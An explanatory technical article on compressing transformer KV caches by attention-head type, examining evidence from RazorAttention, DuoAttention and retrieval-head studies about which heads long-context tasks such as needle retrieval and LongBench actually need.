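# Which attention heads do long-context tasks need? Evidence from KV-cache compression by head type

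## What does cutting a head off from distant text test?

A transformer language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A medium-sized model has about a thousand heads, spread over a few dozen layers, and together they store a record of every token so far, called the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows with the text, and for a very long text it can take up several times as much memory as the model itself.

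Engineers therefore look for parts of the cache that a model can do without. Some methods, such as RazorAttention and *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), sort the heads by type. They let some heads keep the cache for the entire text and leave the others little more than the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. Testing these methods also serves as an experiment on the heads, because it measures which tasks the model can still do when particular heads are cut off from distant text. What we can conclude about those heads depends on exactly how they were cut off and what the model is compared with.

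### Keys, values and the cache

At every layer the model holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k_j of every token j up to that point and converts the results into weights:

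a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

d is the number of entries in each key vector. This conversion, called the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_j, so a head with a weight of 0.9 on one token outputs mostly that token's value. An output matrix then mixes the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the model adds the result to the current token's vector.

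The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in a cache. *Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) divides inference into two stages. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it writes the answer token by token, reading the cache and adding to it at every step.

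In the original transformer, each head has its own keys and values. Most models in this field instead use grouped-query attention (GQA), which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA*. In GQA, several query heads, each with its own attention pattern, share one stored set of keys and values, called a KV head. In the paper's tests on T5-XXL, sharing cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Because the query heads in a group share a cache, trimming it makes them all keep or lose their distant text together.

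The memory bill is easy to work out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8-billion-parameter model 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which makes 128 numbers per head. With two bytes per number, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) thus implies the following cost for one token:

2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 KV heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

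For 2^20 tokens, a little over a million, that comes to about 137 GB, more than a single 80 GB graphics processor can hold. Without GQA, the same model would need four times as much, about 550 GB. Some newer models need less than you would get by counting every layer. In Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, both tested in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), only a minority of layers keep a growing cache.

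### Sinks, windows and truncated heads

Models fail badly when the cache keeps only the most recent tokens and evicts the rest (permanently removes their keys and values), though this is the obvious way to save memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of the latest 1,024. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. When they used four of those places for the first four tokens of the text, perplexity fell to 5.40. The content of the four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60.

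They named such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is useful to it. The first tokens are visible from every later position, so the model easily learns to put the spare weight there. Evicting them removes a large term from the softmax denominator, which sharply raises the weights on all remaining tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued that sinks are useful to a model and studied how context length and model depth affect them.

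A truncated head therefore keeps only the sinks and a recent window of text. In DuoAttention's long-context tests, such a head keeps the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256, a total of 320 entries, however long the text is. The 2023 experiments on sinks truncated every head this way, and the models still predicted text stably for four million tokens, even though they had no access to what had left the window. Stable prediction is thus poor evidence that a model can use distant text, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. A test of that ability has to require information from outside the window.

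Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the sinks, 6% on recent tokens and 4% on everything between. Truncation removes the 4%, and the softmax spreads it over the rest, which leaves 93.75% on the sinks and 6.25% on recent tokens. The output changes little unless the values in the middle are unusually large. Suppose another head puts 70% of its weight on one distant fact, 20% on the sinks and 10% on recent tokens. After truncation it has 67% on the sinks and 33% on recent tokens, and its output no longer contains the fact.

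Truncation only stops a head from reading distant tokens directly. A full-context head (one that keeps the whole text) in layer 5 can bring a distant fact into the vector of a recent token, and a truncated head in layer 10 can then read the fact from that token. The model may still need the layer 10 head to answer a question about the fact, even though that head doesn't need the distant entries in its cache.

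How much memory does all this save? Take a text of L tokens. A full-context head stores L entries and a truncated head stores W, where W is smaller than L. If a share s of the KV heads is truncated, the average head stores (1 − s)L + sW entries. Dividing by L gives the share of the full cache that remains:

(1 − s) + sW/L

The share s is the head sparsity. With s = 0.5, a window of W = 320 tokens and a text of L = 100,000 tokens, the remaining cache is 50.2% of the original. Doubling the window to 640 tokens raises this only to 50.3%. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the 320-token window leaves 58%. On long texts the full-context heads account for nearly all the memory, so a designer who wants a much smaller cache has to truncate more heads.

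The formula describes the cache after the cut, and the moment of the cut varies between methods. Many evict entries only when prefill is over, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, so the peak in memory use stays where it was. This also weakens the experiment. While the model was processing the prompt, every head could still see all the preceding text, and whatever the heads gathered then is already part of the stored keys and values. Cutting them afterwards tests whether they need distant text while the model writes its answer. To test the processing of the prompt as well, a method must trim the cache during prefill, for instance after each chunk of the prompt. (Serving software commonly splits long prompts; the default chunk in the program SGLang is 8,192 tokens.)

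### Retrieval heads

The idea that a few attention heads retrieve most of the information from distant text owes much to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the needle test, in which a tester hides a short fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to repeat it. One of the paper's needles is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, which is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

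They then watched each head while the model wrote its answer. A head counts as copying a token when the model is writing a token of the needle and the head's largest weight falls on that same token inside the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens that head h copies, the retrieval score of the head is

|g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three sets of needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Across four model families, about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero.

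Later work also finds that such heads are few, but their exact share depends partly on the chosen threshold and the model's design. *DySCO* (2026) gives under 5% as typical. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept the threshold of 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3, and found 4% to 10%. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that differ only in how they divide the same width among heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total.

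With GQA, several query heads share each KV head, so the percentage of query heads that are retrieval heads can understate how much of the cache they need. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 query heads but only 256 KV heads. If 5% of the query heads are retrieval heads, there are 51 of them, and in the worst case each uses a different KV head. Protecting them all would then mean keeping the full text in 51 of the 256 KV heads, or 20% of the cache.

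The score is also strict, because it depends only on the single largest weight and counts only literal copying. A head that spreads its weight over a hundred distant sentences, as a summary might require, can score zero while relying heavily on distant text. *DySCO* instead uses heads that direct much of their attention from the question to the context in realistic long-context tasks. A retrieval score of zero is a reason to suspect that a head can do without distant text, and truncating the head tests whether it can.

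### Truncating a head and deleting it

Much of the evidence on retrieval heads comes from deleting heads, which is harsher than truncating them because a truncated head still works on nearby text. Ma and Okazaki delete a head by setting its part of the output matrix to zero, so that nothing it computes reaches later layers.

Wu and colleagues masked the heads with the highest retrieval scores and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm. This is good evidence that the model needs the top-scoring heads for the needle test. It is weaker evidence that those heads need the distant part of their cache, because masking a head also removes whatever it does with the last few hundred tokens.

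A second drawback of deleting a head is that some of the damage may come from the unnatural input this gives later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning as an activation, and that ablations tend to push a model further from its normal operating range than subtler replacements do. In the needle experiments, however, the masked models still wrote fluent sentences with the wrong content, such as advice to go to the beach, which is evidence against a general breakdown. Truncation disturbs the model less and tests the use of distant text more specifically, provided that the head keeps its attention sinks.

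### The tasks

Four tests recur in the literature. The needle test measures the retrieval of one fact. Heads chosen by retrieval score have an advantage on it because that score counts the same copying that the test rewards. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) collects 21 datasets in English and Chinese, including question answering, summarization and code completion. The English ones average 6,711 words. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) generates 13 artificial tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, some of which require following a chain of references or counting words across the whole text. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers seven kinds of application at up to 128,000 tokens. It compares 59 models and finds that needle scores do not reliably predict performance on the other tasks.

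### Sufficient, necessary, dispensable

A(F) is a model's accuracy on one of these tasks when the heads in set F keep full context and all other heads have truncated context. K is the set of heads that a given method chooses to keep. If A(K) is almost as high as the accuracy with the full cache, at least three claims about heads might seem to follow, and each needs a different comparison.

The data most directly test whether the kept heads suffice. This test requires comparing A(K) with the accuracy with the full cache, on the same model and the same questions. The accuracy with every head truncated is also useful, because if a model can answer from the last 256 tokens or from what it learned in training, any choice of K will appear to suffice.

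To test whether the kept heads are necessary, one can make the reverse cut, truncating the heads in K and leaving the others whole, and see whether accuracy falls. Even a large fall needs a control, since cutting any heads might do harm. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) uses careful controls, although it masks heads entirely rather than only cutting them off from distant text. It compares masking the top 58 retrieval heads of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with masking 58 random heads, and then with masking random heads from the same layers. Such controls can weaken a finding, as in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). That paper examines circuits, sets of components that earlier researchers had proposed as the mechanism for some behaviour, and reports that removing one did not always do more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

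In a weak sense, calling the cut heads dispensable just means that K is sufficient, so the model can do without the other heads' access to distant text as long as K stays whole. People often mean something stronger, that these particular heads make little use of distant text. To support that claim, an engineer should also keep a random set R of the same size as K and measure A(R). If random heads do just as well, the method has not identified the idle heads. The model has more full-context heads than the task requires, and many other selections would have worked.

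Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in a model with only two relevant heads. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show this for components in general. Suppose either head can fetch a fact on its own (an OR gate). Keeping either one suffices, so neither is necessary. Each is dispensable while the other remains, but the model fails if it loses both. If the model needs both heads (an AND gate), each is necessary and neither suffices.

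With more heads, random selection helps to tell the two arrangements apart. Suppose a task involves ten heads and an engineer keeps a random half of all the heads in the model. The chance that all ten are kept is about 0.5^10, or one in a thousand, so the model will nearly always fail if the task needs all of them. If any one of the ten is enough, the model will nearly always succeed, because the chance that at least one is kept is about 999 in a thousand.

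Each such result holds for the conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about how one edit changes one measure on one set of prompts. A head that isn't needed to find one sentence in 30,000 tokens may still be needed to summarize the same text, or to find the sentence in 100,000 tokens.

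## Is full context in about 15% of heads enough?

RazorAttention, which Huawei engineers released in July 2024, keeps the KV cache for the entire text in about 15% of a model's heads. On long texts, the other heads keep roughly the latest fifth. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that this removes about 70% of the KV cache with almost no loss of accuracy. To explain the result, they propose a "retrieve and process" hypothesis, in which a few heads retrieve the relevant information from the text and the rest process it. They call the first group retrieval heads, as Wu and colleagues do, but identify them with a different test, which depends on how the model represents token positions.

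### How far an ALiBi head reaches

Some models use ALiBi, a scheme from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) that penalizes distant tokens. When a head processes the token at position m, its score for an earlier token at position n is

q_m·k_n − l_h(m − n)

The slope l_h differs from head to head, and the designers fix it before training. In the original models with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. The penalty grows without limit with distance, while q·k stays within some range, so every head has a distance beyond which it gives any single token almost no weight.

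To find that distance, let B be the largest size that q·k can have, whether positive or negative. A token at distance d then scores at most B − l_h d. The current token's own score carries no penalty and is at least −B. Since the softmax denominator includes the current token, the weight on the distant token is at most

exp(B − l_h d) / exp(−B) = exp(2B − l_h d)

and this is below a chosen threshold ε as soon as

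d > (2B − ln ε) / l_h

Tang and colleagues have B where this formula has 2B, because their proof assumes that the current token's own score is never negative. It can be negative, because queries and keys come from different matrices. The correction makes the distance longer but doesn't change the idea. They estimate B as 2‖W_Q W_K‖(‖γ‖² + ‖b‖²), where ‖W_Q W_K‖ is the most that the head's query and key matrices together can stretch a vector, and γ and b are the learned scale and offset of the normalization layer before the head. The estimate can be too low if the entries of γ are very unequal. Because it uses only the model's weights, an engineer can calculate each head's reach without running the model on any text.

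With B = 5 and ε = 0.001, a head with slope 1/2 reaches 34 tokens, and a head with slope 1/256 reaches about 4,330. The threshold applies to each token separately, so the combined weight of the tokens beyond it can be as high as ε / (1 − exp(−l_h)), which is 0.25% for the first head and 26% for the second.

It takes no experiment to show that steep heads don't need full context, because they cannot use distant tokens directly, whatever they have learned. The same reasoning doesn't establish whether the model needs the flat heads, which can reach distant text but may make little use of it.

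### Echo and induction scores

Most models in this field instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. RoPE has no built-in penalty that prevents a head from attending to distant text, so Tang and colleagues had to measure what the heads attend to.

They generated 2,500 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and ran the model on the resulting 10,000 tokens. Random tokens have no meaning, so a head that picks out one particular earlier token has probably done so by matching. Suppose token A is followed by token B, and the model reaches A again in a later repetition. The head's echo score is the weight it puts on the earlier A, which is identical to the current token. Its induction score is the weight it puts on the earlier B, which is the token the model should write next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had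 described such induction heads in 2022.

RazorAttention gives full context to the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. Huawei's *RoPE编码类型*, an undated guide to the company's compression tool, uses the same percentages in its sample code for Qwen2-72B. In models with grouped-query attention, a whole group keeps full context if any of its query heads qualifies.

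Tang and colleagues write that only about 15% of heads can make effective use of distant information. That figure has to come from accuracy tests, because any ranking of heads by score has a top 15%. Like Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, the echo and induction scores reward only exact matching. In DuoAttention, Xiao and colleagues object that selecting heads by attention scores also overlooks the value vectors and how cutting a head's cache affects the model's final output.

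### What the other heads keep

In a text of N tokens, each of the other heads keeps the first four tokens and a buffer of the most recent

max(4000, N/5)

tokens. From 20,000 tokens upwards, the buffer is a fifth of the text. If we ignore the four sinks, the share of the cache that remains is

0.15 + 0.85/5 = 0.32

which is a compression of 1/0.32 = 3.125 times. The truncated heads account for 0.17 of that 0.32, more than half of the remaining cache. With 100,000 tokens of text, each of them still has the latest 20,000, whereas a truncated head in DuoAttention's long-context tests has 320 entries. RazorAttention thus tests whether most heads can do without the older four fifths of a text, which is a milder cut than leaving them only their immediate surroundings.

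The cache shrinks less on shorter texts. It shrinks by a factor of 1.7 at 8,000 tokens, where the buffer covers half the text, and by 2.8 at 16,000. *ILRe* (2025) reports that the average LongBench input is shorter than 16,000 tokens, so compression for an input of that average length is below the stated factor of 3.125.

Grouped-query attention reduces compression further. Suppose each KV head serves four query heads and the top 15% of query heads are scattered at random. The chance that a group contains at least one top head is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%, so nearly half of the KV heads would keep the full context. The cache would then shrink only about 1.7 times, even for a long text. The compression gets closer to 3.125 times the more the top heads cluster in the same groups.

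RazorAttention doesn't simply discard what lies between the sinks and the buffer. In each truncated head, it replaces the N_d dropped tokens with a single compensation token, whose key and value are their averages:

k̂ = (1/N_d) Σ k_j and v̂ = (1/N_d) Σ v_j, with both sums over the dropped tokens

The head's output then becomes

[N_d exp(q·k̂) v̂ + Σ exp(q·k_n) v_n] / [N_d exp(q·k̂) + Σ exp(q·k_n)]

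where the sums run over the tokens that remain. The factor N_d lets the compensation token count as many times as there were dropped tokens. If all the dropped keys were identical, the result would be exactly what the full cache gives.

The average fails when one dropped token matters much more than the others. Suppose a head drops 10,000 tokens. The token containing the fact needed to answer the question has a score of 12, and the other 9,999 have a score of 0. With the full cache, that token would hold 94% of the weight among the 10,000, because exp(12) is about 163,000. The averaged key has a score of only 0.0012, so the compensation token counts for about 10,000 instead of 173,000, and the fact makes up one ten-thousandth of its value. *MomentKV* (2026) proves that a weight of this form never exceeds the true total of the evicted tokens, and that the shortfall grows as their keys spread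 out along the direction of the query. A compensation token can preserve the gist of the distant text, but it loses almost any single detail.

### Protected heads against random heads

The most informative experiment in *RazorAttention* compares the chosen heads with random ones. Tang and colleagues gave full context to different sets of heads in Qwen1.5-7B, limited the rest to the latest 4,000 tokens, and tested the model on MultiFieldQA-en, a question-answering dataset from LongBench. The revised version (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has different results for this dataset and adds two more, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

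| Heads with full context | MultiFieldQA-en (2024) | MultiFieldQA-en (2025) | HotpotQA (2025) | 2WikiMQA (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.94 | 46.94 | 50.96 | 36.36 |
| Retrieval heads | 45.48 | 46.66 | 50.49 | 36.12 |
| Random heads | 40.70 | 38.33 | 42.46 | 31.97 |
| None | 40.81 | 37.36 | 42.36 | 31.33 |

In the 2024 test, keeping full context in a random set of heads did no better than keeping it in none, while keeping it in the retrieval heads recovered about three quarters of the loss. This is good evidence that it matters which heads keep the full context. It also suggests that the task needs many of the top-ranked heads at once, since a random 15% of heads would probably include a few of them but did not help. Alternatively, the task may depend on a few particular heads that the random draw missed. In either case, the other heads did not make up for the missing ones.

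The table shows that these heads are hard to replace, but it lacks the reverse test, in which the retrieval heads lose their distant text and all the others keep it. Tang and colleagues describe such a test in the 2024 version, where they write that accuracy falls by 16% when the cache of the retrieval heads shrinks, and cite the table. That number can't be derived from the table, whose largest gap is 6.24 points, or 13% of the baseline, and is between random heads and the full cache. The 2025 version omits the claim.

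This test also leaves little room for distant text to matter. With every head truncated to 4,000 tokens, the model still scores 40.81, or 87% of its full score, so the choice of heads can affect only the remaining six points. In an 8,000-token document, a 4,000-token window covers the second half, where many answers will lie.

The differences between the two versions are another reason for caution. Both describe a window of the latest 4,000 tokens, yet the score with no protected heads drops from 40.81 to 37.36. That drop is larger than the gap between protecting random heads and protecting none in either version. Each table gives a single figure for random heads, so the variation between random draws is unknown. The advantage of retrieval heads over random ones is better supported, at four to eight points in all four columns.

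The 2025 scores for retrieval heads almost exactly match those of the complete method on LongBench, which suggests that they were measured with the compensation token. If the random heads were tested without it, the token would account for part of the retrieval heads' advantage. The 2024 column is the cleaner comparison, because Tang and colleagues report its 45.48 as the score before adding the token. With the token, the same model scores 46.66.

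### How accuracy grows with the number of heads

To choose the share of induction heads, Tang and colleagues ran the needle test on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with the echo heads fixed at 1%. The full cache scored 87.05.

| Induction heads with full context | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.54 |
| 8% | 78.40 |
| 11% | 84.55 |
| 14% | 86.59 |

Protecting each additional 3% of heads raises the score by less, first by 8.9 points, then 6.2, then 2.0. At 14% the model is within half a point of the full cache, so choosing about 15% is reasonable for this model and this test. The scores don't show a sharp boundary between retrieval heads and the rest. With 6% of heads protected in total, about the largest share that Wu and colleagues classed as retrieval heads, the model loses a fifth of its score. Either the induction ranking puts some important heads too low, or finding a needle also requires heads that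 rarely copy from it.

The echo heads seem important for such a small group. On Llama2-7B-80K, a model for texts of up to 80,000 tokens, needle retrieval became clearly worse when Tang and colleagues protected only the induction heads. They suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. They did not try protecting a different 1% of heads in place of the echo heads, so we can't tell whether echo heads are special or whether the model just needed a few more protected heads.

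Removing the compensation token also caused a clear decline on the needle test, even though the retrieval heads still had the whole text. The truncated heads must therefore have contributed something through the distant part of their cache. They may have supplied a rough summary of the text, though probably not the needle itself, since an average over thousands of tokens could hardly have restored it. The token may also have helped by filling the gap that eviction leaves in the softmax denominator. In both cases, the truncated heads needed some substitute for the distant tokens, but not the individual tokens themselves.

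### LongBench

On LongBench, Tang and colleagues compared RazorAttention with two methods that treat all heads alike. H2O evicts the tokens that have received the least attention so far. StreamingLLM, the method from the 2023 work on attention sinks, truncates every head's cache. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
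| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 | 17.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 | 22.29 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 | 9.86 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 36.41 | 36.45 | 35.69 | 16.27 |

Baichuan2-13B uses ALiBi, and the distance bound determines its cache. The other three models use RoPE. Llama3-8B, which also has grouped-query attention, loses the most, at 0.58 points.

These averages are close to those of the full cache, but some individual scores change more. Qwen1.5-7B loses 2.1 points on summarizing government reports (GovReport) and gains 3.2 on classifying questions (TREC). Without TREC, its average loss rises from 0.16 to 0.40 points, which is still small.

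Much of RazorAttention's lead over StreamingLLM may come from its larger buffer rather than its choice of heads. With StreamingLLM, Qwen1.5-7B's score on MultiFieldQA-en falls to 18.9, but the same model scores about 40 when every head is truncated to 4,000 recent tokens. StreamingLLM presumably had a far smaller window.

### Longer texts and smaller windows

Tang and colleagues doubled the share of heads with full context to 30%, choosing 28% by induction score and 2% by echo score, when they ran GLM-9B-1M on needle tests of up to about a million tokens. They say retrieval from such long texts needs more heads. The model did almost as well as with the full cache.

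They used 30% again for Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, where the score rose from 92.07 to 92.15 at 16,000 tokens and from 84.93 to 85.90 at 32,000. With a buffer of a fifth of the text, this setting keeps 0.30 + 0.70/5 = 0.44 of the cache, again before any loss from grouped-query attention. But the 15% setting held up in one long test on a bigger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 98.33 on needle tests of up to 128,000 tokens.

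Other methods keep much less of the text in the truncated heads, and they seem to need more full-context heads. *CateKV* (2026) reports that DuoAttention's accuracy declines notably once fewer than 30% of heads keep the whole text.

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) tested RazorAttention's head ranking with a small window on four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Heads not chosen for full context kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, with no compensation token. With 12.5% of heads at full context, the models averaged between 11.6 and 46.9 across six needle tasks of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 92.7 to 99.6 before any heads were restricted. The 8-billion-parameter model originally scored 99.1. It scored 33.9 with 12.5% of its heads at full context, 64.9 with 25%, 82.4 with 50% and 94.1 with 75%.

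This test is much harsher than the original. At 32,000 tokens, RazorAttention would have kept 6,400 recent tokens in each truncated head, plus the sinks and the average of the remaining tokens. Ghaddar and colleagues also applied the small window during prefill. They scored each group of query heads by its average, whereas RazorAttention protects a group if even one of its heads scores high.

Their version of the induction score may also be wrong. They describe it correctly in words, but their formula points to the token before the earlier occurrence instead of the one after it. If their code follows the formula, they ranked the heads by a different property. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the ranking, but they do suggest that 15% was enough in the original tests partly because the other 85% of heads kept so much context.

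## Does measuring the damage find the necessary heads better than reading attention?

RazorAttention ranks heads by what they attend to. DuoAttention, released in October 2024 by Xiao and colleagues at MIT, NVIDIA and other institutions, ranks them by how much truncating their attention harms the model's output. It defines retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". This definition doesn't mention copying, so a head that gathers the topic of a text from many distant sentences can qualify. DuoAttention later applies the same restriction to save memory.

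### Attention weight and damage

A head can attend heavily to distant text and lose little when it is cut off, because the change in its output also depends on the value vectors. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, give the exact change when a head drops a single token j:

a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j)

Here o is the head's output before the cut, and a_j and v_j are the token's weight and value. The same algebra covers truncation, which drops many tokens at once. If the dropped tokens together held a weight of A, the output changes by

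A × (mean value of the kept tokens − mean value of the dropped tokens)

where both means weight each token by the head's attention to it. Suppose one head puts 40% of its weight on distant text, but the two means are only 0.1 apart. Its output moves by 0.04. Another head puts just 5% of its weight on distant text, with means that are 2 apart, and its output moves by 0.1. A ranking by attention would protect the first head, although the second suffers more.

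Later layers may amplify a change in one head's output or make it irrelevant, and no calculation inside that head can show which. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the change at the model's final layer.

### Learning a gate for each KV head

Llama-3-8B has 256 KV heads, far too many for anyone to test every combination of truncated heads. Xiao and colleagues instead gave each KV head a gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of the head's output:

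output = α × (output with full context) + (1 − α) × (output when truncated)

At α = 1 the head works normally, and at α = 0 it is a truncated head. All gates start at 1, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed.

The training texts come from BookSum, a collection of books. Each text contains ten passkeys, random sequences of 32 words hidden at random places, and the model has to recall all ten at the end. To do this, it must use distant text, which ordinary text seldom requires. The texts range from 1,000 tokens to a maximum that depends on the model. For both models in the long-context tests, the maximum is 32,000 tokens.

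The distillation loss compares the final layer's vectors in the gated model, H_mixed, with those in the original model, H_full:

L_distill = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (H_full^(i)[j] − H_mixed^(i)[j])²

where i runs over the N training texts and j over the passkey tokens at the end of each. An L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the gates, pushes every gate towards zero. The total loss is

L = L_distill + 0.05 × Σ α

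Training takes 2,000 steps with one text per step, or several hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

A simplified case shows what a gate measures. Suppose that only one head matters, and that truncating it completely would cause a distillation loss of c. If the error in the final vectors is proportional to 1 − α, the total loss is c(1 − α)² + 0.05α, which is smallest at

α = 1 − 0.025/c

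or at zero if c is below 0.025. A head with c = 0.05 ends with a gate of 0.5, and a head with c = 0.25 ends with 0.9. The gate rises with the damage, and a head that the model hardly misses ends at zero.

Heads that can replace each other complicate this. Suppose two heads do the same job, and the final vectors stay correct as long as their gates add up to 1. Gates of 1 and 0 then give exactly the same loss as gates of 0.5 and 0.5. A head with a gate of 0 may therefore be just as capable as its partner with a gate of 1, and may have used distant text just as much before losing access to it.

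After training, a KV head keeps full context if its gate α exceeds a threshold τ, and the method truncates its context otherwise. The engineer sets τ to reach a chosen head sparsity, not to keep damage below a limit. τ is the matching quantile of the gates, so for a sparsity of 0.5 it is the median gate. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose the shares of 25% and 50% in the results, and these shares are not estimates from training of how many heads are necessary. Rounding each gate to 0 or 1 also makes the deployed model differ from the trained one, where a gate could be 0.4.

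### Passkeys and needles

In needle tests, Xiao and colleagues used a version of Llama-3-8B extended to about a million tokens. The model did about as well with full context in half of its KV heads as with the full cache, at lengths up to 1,048,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B-32K, which has no grouped-query attention, needed full context in only 25% of its heads. H2O, StreamingLLM and two other eviction methods all missed needles at various depths with a similar amount of cache.

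The gates for the million-token model were trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens. The heads selected this way were still enough at more than 30 times that length, so which heads are needed doesn't seem to depend much on text length, at least for finding a single fact.

A preliminary passkey experiment included a test missing from *RazorAttention*, which was to truncate the retrieval heads instead of the others. This severely reduced accuracy, while truncating the other heads had little effect. The result is direct evidence that recalling a passkey requires at least some of the retrieval heads to have access to distant text.

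Xiao and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The model had to recall an eight-word passkey placed at each of 100 depths in a 30,000-word text. Gates trained on passkeys did clearly better than gates trained on ordinary language modelling, which counts the loss on every token of natural text. They also did better than selection by attention patterns, the approach of RazorAttention and the earlier method FastGen. The passkey-trained gates and the attention-based method used the same passkey texts, so the difference between them comes from the measure rather than the data.

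However, this comparison favours DuoAttention's gates, because the test task is nearly the same as the one they were trained on. It shows that measuring damage on passkey retrieval finds the heads needed for that task better than reading attention does, but other tasks may need other heads.

There is some evidence that the choice of heads carries over to other tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Llama-3-70B scored 47.09% with half of its KV heads truncated to 80 tokens, compared with 47.85% with the full cache. StreamingLLM, which truncates all heads alike, scored 5.57% with the same total cache budget.

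### LongBench by task

LongBench is a broader check, and the averages for Llama-3-8B look good. The table shows the averages over all 21 datasets and individual scores for 12.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, full cache | Llama-3-8B, 50% of KV heads | Llama-2-7B, full cache | Llama-2-7B, 25% of KV heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 | 40.08 | 40.21 | 37.52 | 34.49 |
| LSHT (classifying Chinese news) | 38.00 | 30.00 | 34.50 | 25.50 |
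| TREC (classifying questions) | 71.50 | 71.00 | 71.50 | 68.50 |
| SAMSum (summarizing chats) | 42.51 | 41.83 | 42.10 | 33.10 |
| GovReport (summarizing reports) | 34.23 | 32.72 | 31.23 | 27.98 |
| Qasper (questions on research papers) | 29.21 | 26.93 | 33.23 | 26.59 |
| MultiFieldQA-en (questions on one document) | 52.62 | 51.44 | 33.95 | 25.49 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 26.56 | 24.54 | 24.11 | 20.49 |
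| HotpotQA (questions on several passages) | 40.37 | 41.63 | 47.98 | 50.44 |
| PassageRetrieval-en (finding a passage) | 81.00 | 87.00 | 50.92 | 47.25 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 87.70 | 87.14 | 86.21 | 86.15 |
| LCC (completing code in one file) | 38.19 | 44.16 | 51.21 | 48.34 |
| RepoBench-P (completing code across files) | 38.94 | 46.12 | 51.58 | 48.58 |

Llama-3-8B did worse on 13 of the 21 datasets, better on seven and the same on one. The two code datasets gained 13 points in total, which offset most of the losses elsewhere. The average over all 21 datasets rose by 0.13 points, but the average over the 19 non-code datasets fell by 0.54. The largest loss was eight points, on LSHT.

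The gain on LCC probably has little to do with choosing the right heads. H2O, StreamingLLM and a similar method called TOVA also beat the full cache there, scoring between 41.9 and 43.1. This model seems to complete code better when it sees less distant text. On RepoBench-P the best of those three methods reached only 40.14, so DuoAttention's choice of heads may have helped on that task.

With DuoAttention, Llama-2-7B scored lower on 17 datasets, and its average fell by 8%. The same 25% of heads had been enough for the needle test, so passing that test doesn't show that they are enough for summaries or questions about a whole paper. StreamingLLM, which treats all heads alike, averaged 27.80 with the same budget, so DuoAttention recovered about 69% of what the model lost under StreamingLLM.

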